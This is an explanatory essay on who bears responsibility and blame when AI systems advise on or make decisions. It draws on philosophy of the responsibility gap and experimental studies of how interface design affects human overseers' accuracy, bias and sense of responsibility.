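# Interface design and legal accountability when decisions are delegated to AI

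## Responsibility, accountability and liability when a machine takes part in a decision

Banks, hospitals, public agencies and carmakers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise on decisions and sometimes to make them. In *decision support*, an AI system gives a recommendation or score and a person makes the decision. In a *delegated decision*, the system makes or carries out the decision and no person decides the individual case. *Human oversight* means that a person monitors the system and can correct, override or stop it. The design of the screens and procedures around the system affects what that person can notice and change, and therefore what they can fairly be blamed for.

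When an AI system helps decide a loan application, it can be unclear who refused the loan. Suppose a self-employed courier asks a bank for money to replace a van. An AI system that the bank bought from a software firm turns her file into a risk score. The score falls below a cut-off that the bank's managers chose, so a clerk's screen shows the word "decline" and a button marked "confirm". The clerk clicks the button and opens the next file. The bank's records list the clerk as the person who refused the loan, though the clerk may have read only the word "decline". In practice the score determined the outcome, but it led to a refusal because of the cut-off the managers chose. The software firm chose the data behind the score but did not know about the courier.

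The software firm is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. The bank is the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. The clerk is the *overseer*, the person assigned to human oversight, and the courier is the *affected person*, whom the decision concerns or harms. This arrangement is formally decision support, but if the clerk confirms everything, it is hard to tell from a delegated decision.

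### Moral responsibility, accountability and liability

To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fit target of praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require that the person had enough control over the action and enough knowledge of it. Suppose John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and some alternative, though philosophers dispute the details of each. The clerk knows that her click refuses a loan, but she may not know that the score works badly for self-employed people, and she may believe she has no real alternative to confirming.

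Ignorance does not always excuse. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for his ignorance. Michael Zimmerman and others reply that people are to blame for ignorance only if it results from an earlier lapse that they knew was a lapse. Because such lapses are rare, they conclude that much everyday blame is unfounded. Their opponents think it can be enough that a person could have found out. This disagreement matters for the clerk because hardly anyone at a bank knowingly decides to stay ignorant of a model's flaws, and people skip the training module because they have forty files waiting.

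Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European governance, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, resignation or bad publicity. Bovens requires that consequences be possible because without them the actor is only supplying information, so transparency alone is not enough. A bank that posts a description of its scoring model online is accountable to the courier only if it has to answer to her or a regulator and risks consequences for a poor answer.

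Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and its conditions differ between branches of law. Some forms, such as strict liability (which needs no proof of fault), require only fairly simple causal control over events. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

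A person or firm can be responsible, accountable or liable without being the other two. Under strict liability, a bank may have to compensate a customer even though nobody there did anything wrong. A new head of lending may have to explain to a supervisor why loans were refused before she arrived, though she is not to blame for the refusals and owes nobody money. An analyst who noticed that the score disadvantaged applicants from one district and kept quiet is morally responsible, even if the analyst is not legally liable and is never asked to explain.

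### What the human can change

Engineers describe a human's role by how closely the person is involved in each decision. A human *in the loop* takes an active part in each one, typically by approving it. A human *on the loop* watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. A human *in command* sets goals and limits and leaves individual decisions to the machine. A human is *out of the loop* when the system runs without human input or intervention.

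These labels give little information about what the human can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) provides a more precise test from computability theory, the mathematics of what a procedure can compute. It models the machine as a program that can pause and query an outside source, called an oracle, and the human as that oracle. A query is *real* only if the computation can branch at that point and the branches can end in different outputs. Stopping the machine does not count as an output.

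If the program makes no real queries, the human does *trivial monitoring*. The program computes a fixed function of its inputs, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. If it makes exactly one real query and returns the answer as its result, the human performs an *endpoint action*, which corresponds to a many-one reduction in mathematics. If it can make several real queries, with no limit set beforehand, the arrangement is an *involved interaction*, which corresponds to a Turing reduction. A clerk who can only confirm "decline" or abandon the file is therefore doing trivial monitoring, even if the bank describes the role differently. If the screen also has buttons for approving the loan and for sending it to a senior colleague, the click is an endpoint action. A clerk who can correct the courier's stated income, ask for a new score and query that one too is in an involved interaction.

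Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction for safety, since the person gets more chances to catch an error. They also note that each extra exchange makes the result harder to predict, and they argue that arrangements which make the machine's steps easier to follow also blur who is responsible for the outcome. The classification covers only what a human's answer could change, not whether the human had the time or knowledge to give a considered one. Someone who has three buttons and always presses the recommended one still performs an endpoint action. This behavior is common because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

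### How AI systems differ from earlier tools

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias traces a workable rule for dividing blame over older machines to the operating manual. By specifying what the device will do in normal use, the manual transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns the house down in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

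AI systems make this rule harder to apply in several ways. Programmers of conventional software write its behaviour line by line and can, in principle, find the line that went wrong. Developers of a learning system supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until the outputs fit, so nobody writes the rule for turning down the courier. It is also hard to work out that rule from the trained model. Matthias calls neural networks black boxes, whose contents people can infer only by testing them. Researchers have since found ways to read parts of such networks, but much remains obscure.

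Unlike a credit score, which is a number on a known scale, a system that writes text or operates other software can produce outputs that nobody listed in advance. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, asks how anyone could certify an unbounded system.

Some systems also change after release. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that learn from passenger traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they learn to wait there, and afterwards they have to adapt again. They learn by trial and error, so they make mistakes even when working properly. With many current models, the provider instead fixes the weights and later replaces them with a new version, so the clerk may see a different score for the same file after an update. This gives the provider more control than the lift-maker has in Matthias's example.

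Many organisations also contribute. The provider may build on another firm's model, train it on a credit bureau's records and sell it to a bank that adds its own cut-off. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this in 1996 as the "problem of many hands". Her example, which Elish takes up, was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives were involved that the responsibility of key individuals became hard to see.

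### The responsibility gap

Matthias drew a conclusion from the rise of learning machines that philosophers still argue over. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, and control includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour in detail, because training and then the operating environment shape it.
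3. Often the operator cannot supervise it either, because the machine has better information or acts too fast.
4. Society will not give up such machines, since simpler programs cannot do the work.
5. Some machines will therefore cause harm for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility.

The last step describes the *responsibility gap*. Adding a human checker does not always close it. One of Matthias's cases is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. The system is intended for places without an experienced pathologist, and it would be unnecessary if an expert were there to verify each diagnosis.

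Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) reaches a harsher verdict by ruling out each party who might be held responsible. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers are not to blame if they warned of its limits, or if the machine, having learned from experience, chose something they could neither predict nor control. Officers who fire artillery answer for shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell does not select its target, and it would be unjust to punish an officer for a choice the machine made. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but cannot answer for what they do. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death,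 he concludes that using these weapons is unethical, whereas Matthias had thought abstention unrealistic.

Sparrow also doubts that a final human decision removes the difficulty. A fighter pilot may fire because an AI-run display marks an aircraft as hostile. If the marking is wrong, the decision rests on an error that the pilot did not make and perhaps could not detect. The loan clerk is in much the same position, with less at stake and usually more time to decide.

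Neither argument fits a credit score as neatly as this comparison suggests. Sparrow's argument requires a machine that chooses for itself in some robust sense. He grants that existing weapons still resemble artillery in this respect, and a scoring model surely does too. Matthias's argument requires only unpredictability, so it applies more widely, but its dismissal of statistical knowledge is weak. He says that knowing how 97 per cent of lifts perform is no guarantee against error, yet people regularly bear responsibility for risks they knew only as rates. A bank that has measured how often its model wrongly refuses people knows it will happen again, even if it cannot predict to whom. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

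He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper. Separating them shrinks the gap, because even if nobody deserves blame for refusing the courier, the bank can still owe her an explanation and, where the law provides for it, money.

### Replies: answerable people, tracking and tracing

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens answer Sparrow with what they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Consent makes the arrangement less unfair, since the blame no longer comes as a surprise. But it gives the volunteer no more control, and naming someone who cannot influence the outcome establishes who is responsible while doing little to protect anyone else.

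Another reply places responsibility on the people who built and installed the system. A 2026 article on AIhub warns that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from the human choices in every training run, permission boundary and deployment. The article still finds an "accountability vacuum" around autonomous systems because no single actor controls the whole chain of events, machines act faster than people can intervene, and existing norms fit human decisions made one after another. The first cause makes it laborious to establish who did what, but it does not imply that no one contributed to the failure.

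Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven focus on what to build rather than whom to blame afterwards. They set out two necessary conditions for *meaningful human control*, adapting a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. This means that if the facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have differed to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very successfully because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A credit model that relied on postcodes could fail in the same way. Even if its overall accuracy were good, the courier could double her income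 without changing her score.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. The condition is not met if different people hold the two kinds of understanding. For example, the provider's engineers might know that the score is unreliable for self-employed people but assume the bank will catch the errors, while the branch manager accepts responsibility for the refusals but believes the score is reliable for everybody.

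On this account, a person can have control from a distance through careful planning, and standing next to a button is not enough. Designers also have a duty to operators. A pilot ought to check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency, so their designers must not make that check impossible or unduly difficult. The bank's provider would likewise have to supply a screen where a clerk can find out which factors go into the score and where it tends to be wrong.

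Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their conditions leave room for disagreement about whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough. They also accept that a weapon which carries out a commander's unlawful attack as intended is under meaningful human control. Their account provides a way to identify a culprit in that case, but meeting the conditions does not make the system a good one.

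### The moral crumple zone

Matthias and Sparrow feared that nobody could fairly be blamed. Elish describes the opposite failure, in which people blame the nearest human, who had little control. She calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times*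 read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Managers had skimped on valve testing and tolerated a clogging pipe for weeks, but the early coverage concentrated on the operators.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how an interface can mislead its users. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and control passed to a crew whose two junior pilots had flown mostly Airbus aircraft, in which pilots monitor more than they steer. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angle, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning came back. All 228 people aboard died. The French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, along with training and the crew's responses, while American news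 outlets emphasized the pilots' role.

Elish does not deny that these operators made mistakes. Her evidence is a close reading of a few famous accidents and their press coverage, mostly American, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 overdoses, which the *New York Times* blamed on a "Computer Mistake" in its headline. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident. She expects more of them around self-driving cars, and points to the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. She studies perceived blame, not legal liability, but she suspects that perceptions influence official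 reports and that people who believe themselves at fault may never use their legal rights.

Certification can help shift blame onto the human operator. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and they count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so when that interaction fails, only the pilot is left to blame. A bank can unintentionally create the same problem if it validates its scoring model on past loans and instructs its clerks in writing to review every score, but never tests whether a clerk with forty files and one button can do so.

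## How the display of machine advice changes human decisions

What a clerk's screen shows her, and when, partly determines whether she can catch a wrong score when she has forty files to handle. Automation bias, a term used in the European Union's AI Act, leads her to accept a wrong "decline" that she would have questioned if she had read the file without the machine's advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. A change to the screen that reduces one error can easily increase the other, so a designer has to measure both.

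### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose the decision is yes or no, and the AI system gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overrides a share *f* of the right ones. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors the reviewer missed, and the second counts the errors she added. Review lowers the total only if *e·d* > (1 − *e*)*·f*.

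If a system decides 1,000 loan files and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, a clerk who catches 40 per cent of its errors corrects 20 of the 50 wrong decisions. She reduces the total number of errors only if she overrides fewer than 20 of the 950 right decisions, so *f*, the share of right decisions she overrides, has to stay below about 2.1 per cent. If *f* is 5 per cent, she adds about 48 errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 78.

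The limit gets tighter as the system improves. If only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong and the clerk still catches 40 per cent of the errors, *f* has to stay below about 0.4 per cent. A clerk who improved decisions when working with a mediocre model can therefore make them worse when working with a good one, even if her habits stay the same.

In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be right. A bank could check this by examining a sample of overrides, though some would be hard to judge because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The formula also gives every error the same weight. In cancer screening, a reviewer might mostly catch tumours the machine missed, while her own mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary scans. If a missed tumour counts as ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the limit on *f* in the first example rises from 2.1 to about 21 per cent.

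### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

The bank could show the clerk the score with the file, or only after she has formed a view. In March 2019, Green and Chen compared these arrangements in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked 1,156 online workers to estimate how likely a criminal defendant was to be rearrested or miss court if released before trial. Another 732 estimated how likely a borrower was to default. Each worker read 40 short profiles.

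Some workers saw no model estimate, and some saw one beside the profile. Others gave their own estimate first, then saw the model's and could revise. Another group saw the model's estimate and learned the true outcome after each case. Green and Chen scored each answer as one minus the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect answer earns 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent earns 0.75.

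| Condition | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model estimate | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model estimate shown with the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model estimate shown, true outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Without the model, the workers in the pretrial task did no better than someone who always says 50 per cent. Answering before seeing the model's estimate gave the best human results in both tasks, but its advantage over seeing the estimate immediately was only 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations.

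Having workers answer before they saw the model's estimate had a larger effect on racial bias. When the estimate was higher than people's unaided guesses, workers who saw it at once moved halfway towards it for Black defendants and 12 per cent of the way for white defendants, a gap of 38 percentage points. Among workers who answered first, the gap was 7 points.

Learning the outcomes made workers less accurate. An outcome is always yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many workers began to answer 0 or 100 per cent.

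Workers who answered first did not learn when to trust the model. Each worker saw a different set of 40 cases, so the model did better for some than for others. In the answer-first group, workers who rated the model as more accurate had tended to see it do worse. Answering first might therefore make the clerk slightly more accurate on average but no better at spotting a wrong score.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, separately examined cases where the advice was wrong. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that interrupts snap judgements. They had to answer first, wait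 30 seconds for the advice or click a button to see it.

In cases where the AI was wrong, workers with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who saw the advice immediately and 27 per cent for those with a forcing function. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. It reduced acceptance of the wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a delay to an answer-first rule.

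Over all the meals, accuracy was about the same with both approaches, at 56 per cent with immediate advice and 57 per cent with forcing. Because the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, these averages imply that workers got about 72 per cent of those meals right with immediate advice and about 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have reduced correct reliance as well as mistaken reliance. In the terms of the formula, it raised *d* from 8 to 27 per cent, but it probably also raised *f* from about 28 to 33 per cent. The forced group would have needed an *f* of 9 per cent to match somebody who accepted every suggestion, who would have scored 75 per cent.

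The workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A bank that lets its clerks vote on a new screen might therefore choose the one on which they miss the most errors. On the full task, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing clearly improved results when the advice was wrong only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

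Online experiments like these may be a poor guide to what happens in a bank. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), another crowdsourcing study, participants did not anchor on the risk scores, and they spent under ten seconds on most cases. People who spend so little time may not accept or resist advice the way a loan officer would.

### Confidence scores and explanations

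A confidence figure could help the clerk decide which of her forty files to check again. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports tests of this idea with 1,626 users, who either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate as the people, which gave each a fair chance of catching the other's mistakes. The AI systems were right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions, compared with 85 to 87 per cent and 67 per cent for the people.

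In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them in the half where it was less confident. A reviewer who read only that half closely could have caught nearly all the errors. But the model's raw confidence scores did not match how often it was right, and the researchers had to correct them before showing them to anyone. A provider that skips this step could direct the clerk's attention to the wrong files.

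People who saw a recommendation and a confidence figure did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve results further. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, and for the test questions it was a short written argument. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out.

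An explanation of this kind gives reasons for only one answer. If the clerk's screen adds "irregular income, short trading history" to the word "decline", the refusal looks better founded whether or not the courier can repay. In a pilot with 50 workers per condition, highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced the influence of wrong advice but did not help when the AI was right. The researchers then showed the counter-evidence only when confidence was low, but the net change was still minimal.

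In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues also told one group how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. This group did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom check each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the system's competence, which a detailed explanation improves just by being there.

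### The pooled evidence, 2024 and 2026

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. For decisions among fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27. Neither explanations nor confidence figures from the AI made a significant difference.

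The relative ability of the person and the machine mattered much more than how the advice was displayed. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73 per cent, for different tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, and with the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. People alone identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. If so, human review works best where people are better than the machine. A bank usually buys a scoring model because it expects the model to outperform its clerks, so review by those clerks is less likely to improve decisions.

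Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers on experiments with generative AI and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so more capable systems have not removed the shortfall.

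The finding on explanations did change, and experiments in which the AI gave an explanation now show larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because they are between different experiments that also differed in other ways. A gain over people working alone also does not mean that people caught more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their average accuracy, even if they also accept more of its errors. The new result is therefore compatible with the earlier one on beer and book reviews.

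Dividing the work looks more promising than improving the explanation. Experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of a task showed better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone, but only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried a fixed division of this kind. At the bank, the model might estimate the risk of default while the clerk checks that the courier's income and debts are correct, without being asked for a second estimate of the risk.

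### Recruiters and lenders overseeing a biased system

Most of the evidence so far comes from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, but the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a large experiment with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also played a game in which they received a loan that was then tripled, and chose how much to pay back.

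The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 participants worked alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic model. The screen showed pluses and minuses for each of an applicant's characteristics, along with an overall grade. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had actually done.

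Even when the two overall grades were far apart, participants chose the recommended applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Despite the warning, participants with a generic model followed it as readily as those with a fair model followed theirs, and afterwards the two groups rated their models as equally fair.

Participants seldom followed the advice, but this did not protect the applicants. Working alone, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair models, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic models, participants chose Italians less often, and their choices shifted against women. The conference paper reports this shift against women for participants as a whole, whereas the detailed analysis, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), attributes it to male participants.

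Participants also gave up money by ignoring the advice. Lenders with a generic model got back 109.8 points for every 100 they lent, about the same as lenders with no AI (109.1). If they had followed every recommendation, they would have got back 119.8. Lenders with the fair model got back 107.2 and would have got back 114.9 if they had followed every recommendation. These figures may overstate the models' performance, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test them on.

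Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This offers applicants little reassurance, because an overseer who rejects nearly half of a biased system's recommendations can still pass on its bias, depending on which ones she rejects. Participants overrode the fair models partly to suit their own preferences, and they followed the generic models more often when the recommendations matched those preferences.

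In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Participants' self-reported reliance on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. A bank will therefore learn little about whether its clerks review scores critically by surveying them.

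The participants were real professionals, but instead of doing their usual work, such as recruitment, they predicted how many sums a stranger could do. Without AI, they chose no better than chance, so they may have lacked the expertise that makes human oversight useful. The experiment is therefore better evidence about bias than about how often an experienced loan officer catches a mistake.

The EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Green and Chen found that telling people the outcome of every case made them perform worse, so a monthly summary of a clerk's overrides might help her more than an alert whenever a borrower defaults.

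### Attention and the effort of an override

On many screens, accepting the advice takes one click, while overriding it requires a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Green and Chen tested a mild version of this imbalance by filling in the model's estimate as the default answer. Workers who saw this default did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who saw the estimate beside an empty form, but changing the default took only another click. Some American courts go further by treating the score as the presumptive answer and requiring judges to justify any departure.

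Requiring people to give reasons for overrides could deter careless ones, which lowers *f*, but also hesitant, correct ones, which lowers *d*. Whether the requirement helps depends on which falls more, and the pre-filled form could not show this. People who have their own reasons to resist a recommendation can still override it. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges often overrode risk scores that favoured release, and the tools produced no significant, lasting rise in releases.

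People can't pay attention to everything when a system produces more output than they can read, and those who approve requests from AI agents face a version of this problem called approval fatigue. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months studying a slower kind of oversight, in which eight university tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. There were 2,493 interactions over the term, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week.

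The tutors could manage the workload, but they found it repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One of them did not mind that it took time, but felt that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments
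- a page for sharing cases with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' earlier comments

Tutors most valued the filter and the page for sharing cases. In the questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But they were still unsure whether their work made a difference, because the assistant's behaviour had changed only once in response to it. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this if the overseer's corrections do not reach the system.

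The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, about what counted as a bad answer, because nobody had told them how the assistant ought to behave. Until somebody decides how it should behave, *d* and *f* cannot be measured. The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks on the new interface, so it provides only tentative evidence about what makes oversight bearable. It did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, and tutors who enjoy the work more may not catch more of them.

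### Loss of skill

These experiments were short, so they tested people with the skills they already had. The meal study took about 15 minutes, and the risk-score study covered 40 cases. A clerk may use a scoring model for years. If she relies on the score instead of reading accounts, she may gradually lose the ability to recognise a wrong score. In the formula, *d* would fall while *e* stayed the same, and the decline would not appear in the bank's figures on the model's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results do not establish what happens to learning or the retention of skills.

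Over a short period, the effect can go the other way. In Green and Chen's answer-first group, people made an initial estimate before they saw the model's figure for each case. These estimates were better than those of workers who never saw the model, scoring 0.772 against 0.750 in the pretrial task and 0.799 against 0.757 in the loan task. The group had apparently learned from the model's estimates for earlier cases. But these were novices learning the basics in one sitting. An experienced loan officer has less to learn and already has skills she could lose, although answering first at least keeps her in practice.

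Learning from the machine can also weaken oversight. Some tutors valued reviewing the assistant's conversations because they learned how it answers students. Faas and colleagues warn that designing the work around this benefit could make overseers' judgement depend on the system they are meant to assess. A tutor who has learned from the assistant what a good answer looks like will probably miss mistakes that the assistant makes consistently.

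Loss of skill is difficult to measure outside a laboratory. If staff work less well without AI than they did before it arrived, the reason may instead be that cases have become harder, the workload has grown, or staff now switch the system off only for unusual cases. A bank could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning some clerks to regular sessions without the AI's score, then giving all the clerks the same set of old files with known outcomes.

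## How workflow and limited choices change who feels and gets the blame

Suppose the bank wrongly refuses the courier a loan and she loses her business. The clerk who clicked "confirm" may or may not feel responsible, and people who hear the story may blame the clerk, the bank or the software. If the courier sued, a court would decide whether anybody owed her money. Researchers study these reactions separately by asking overseers how responsible they feel, observers whom they blame, and members of the public how they would decide as jurors. These are all questionnaire answers, not court judgments. They can also differ from one another, since a screen may make the clerk feel less responsible while others still blame her because her name is on the refusal.

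### Fewer options and felt responsibility

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested what happens when software narrows an overseer's choices. They had 274 online participants watch ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying by itself. Near the end of each video, an alarm sounded because the drone was in trouble, for example from strong wind or a failing battery. Ten seconds later, the participant saw six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available.

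In the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and the system always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for that crash.

People with only one working button felt less responsible than everyone else, while having two buttons instead of six made no significant difference. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. These two ratings correspond to control and knowledge, which philosophers usually require for blame. Participants did not clearly hold the developer or the system more responsible instead. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups, and ratings of the system differed only in being more spread out with one button than with six.

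The single-button group was also the only one that decided more accurately, as expected when the only available button is the correct one. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, restricting people's choices made the drone safer only when the restriction was so severe that they stopped feeling responsible. But overseers are often employed so that a person is responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required at all when the human adds nothing to the safest design.

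The gain in safety also depended on the system being right all nine times. With a single button, both *d* and *f* in the earlier formula are roughly zero, so the error rate after review is the machine's own. If the system greyed out the right action in one emergency in ten, the overseer would crash the drone in each of those emergencies, whereas someone with six buttons might save it.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same participants, reports that people with one button found the work less meaningful and felt less autonomous. The gap in autonomy between the one-button and four-button groups grew from about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale after the first video to about 0.7 after the fifth. A clerk would do such work for years, much longer than the participants did. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main job was to type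 data into an AI system and pass on its decision. The officers began to manipulate the data to influence the result.

### Pseudo-choices

Since two buttons were enough to keep people feeling responsible, a designer might add a second button just to produce that feeling. Faas and colleagues warn against such *pseudo-choices*, which give the overseer something to select but no real way to prevent the harm. Rejecting every action was probably a pseudo-choice, since it could not save the drone, and participants did it in under 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues argue that oversight built on pseudo-choices is ineffective, gives no fair basis for holding the overseer responsible, and should not satisfy laws such as the EU's AI Act.

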